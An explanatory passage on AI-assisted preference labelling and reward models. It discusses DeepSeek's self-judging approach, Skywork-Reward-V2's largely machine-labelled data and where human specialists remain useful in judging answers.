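DeepSeek has gone furthest in replacing comparisons. *DeepSeek-V4* describes using reinforcement learning to train the policy to judge answers as well as write them, so that improvements in its reasoning also improve its judgments. DeepSeek reports better results from this approach, using only a small, varied set of human annotations, but gives no figures comparing it with a conventional reward model. A policy that judges its own answers may miss the mistakes it tends to make, and training both abilities together could reinforce those mistakes.

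DeepSeek's next report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It attributes essentially all of the model's post-training gains to larger, more varied and more easily verified sets of generated tasks, with no new training algorithm. This is good evidence that building checkable tasks improves models, but it doesn't show whether putting the same effort into human comparisons would have improved qualities those tasks don't test.

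### How much human judgement is still needed?

Those who expect machines to take over most labelling can cite Skywork-Reward-V2, where models handled at least 25 million of the 26 million training pairs without a person checking each one. The largest gains came during the stage with no human involvement. AI judges also improve whenever the underlying language models do, and a model developer can apply a new criterion immediately instead of waiting weeks for a vendor. People make mistakes too, as the developers did when they misjudged programs in the study by Liu, Nguyen and colleagues.

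The argument for keeping specialists is that someone has to notice when an AI judge is wrong. If a judge overvalues long answers, its labels will favour them too. Microsoft AI used human preferences to correct such a bias, and the methods that improved the judges' reasoning took their reference evidence from human feedback. In Skywork's experiments, AI labels helped much more when human-labelled examples guided them. A program can't replace people in judging tone, clarity or the right amount of detail, because it needs a definition of success and nobody has a complete one for these qualities.

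Neither argument implies that people must label most of the data. Machines can already handle tasks with reliable checks and the many pairs on which a good reward model and an AI judge agree. Specialists are most useful where the reward model and the judge disagree, where a new kind of answer appears, or where a mistake would have serious consequences. They also need time and good tools, since a hurried annotator who sees only the two answers adds little that an AI judge couldn't.
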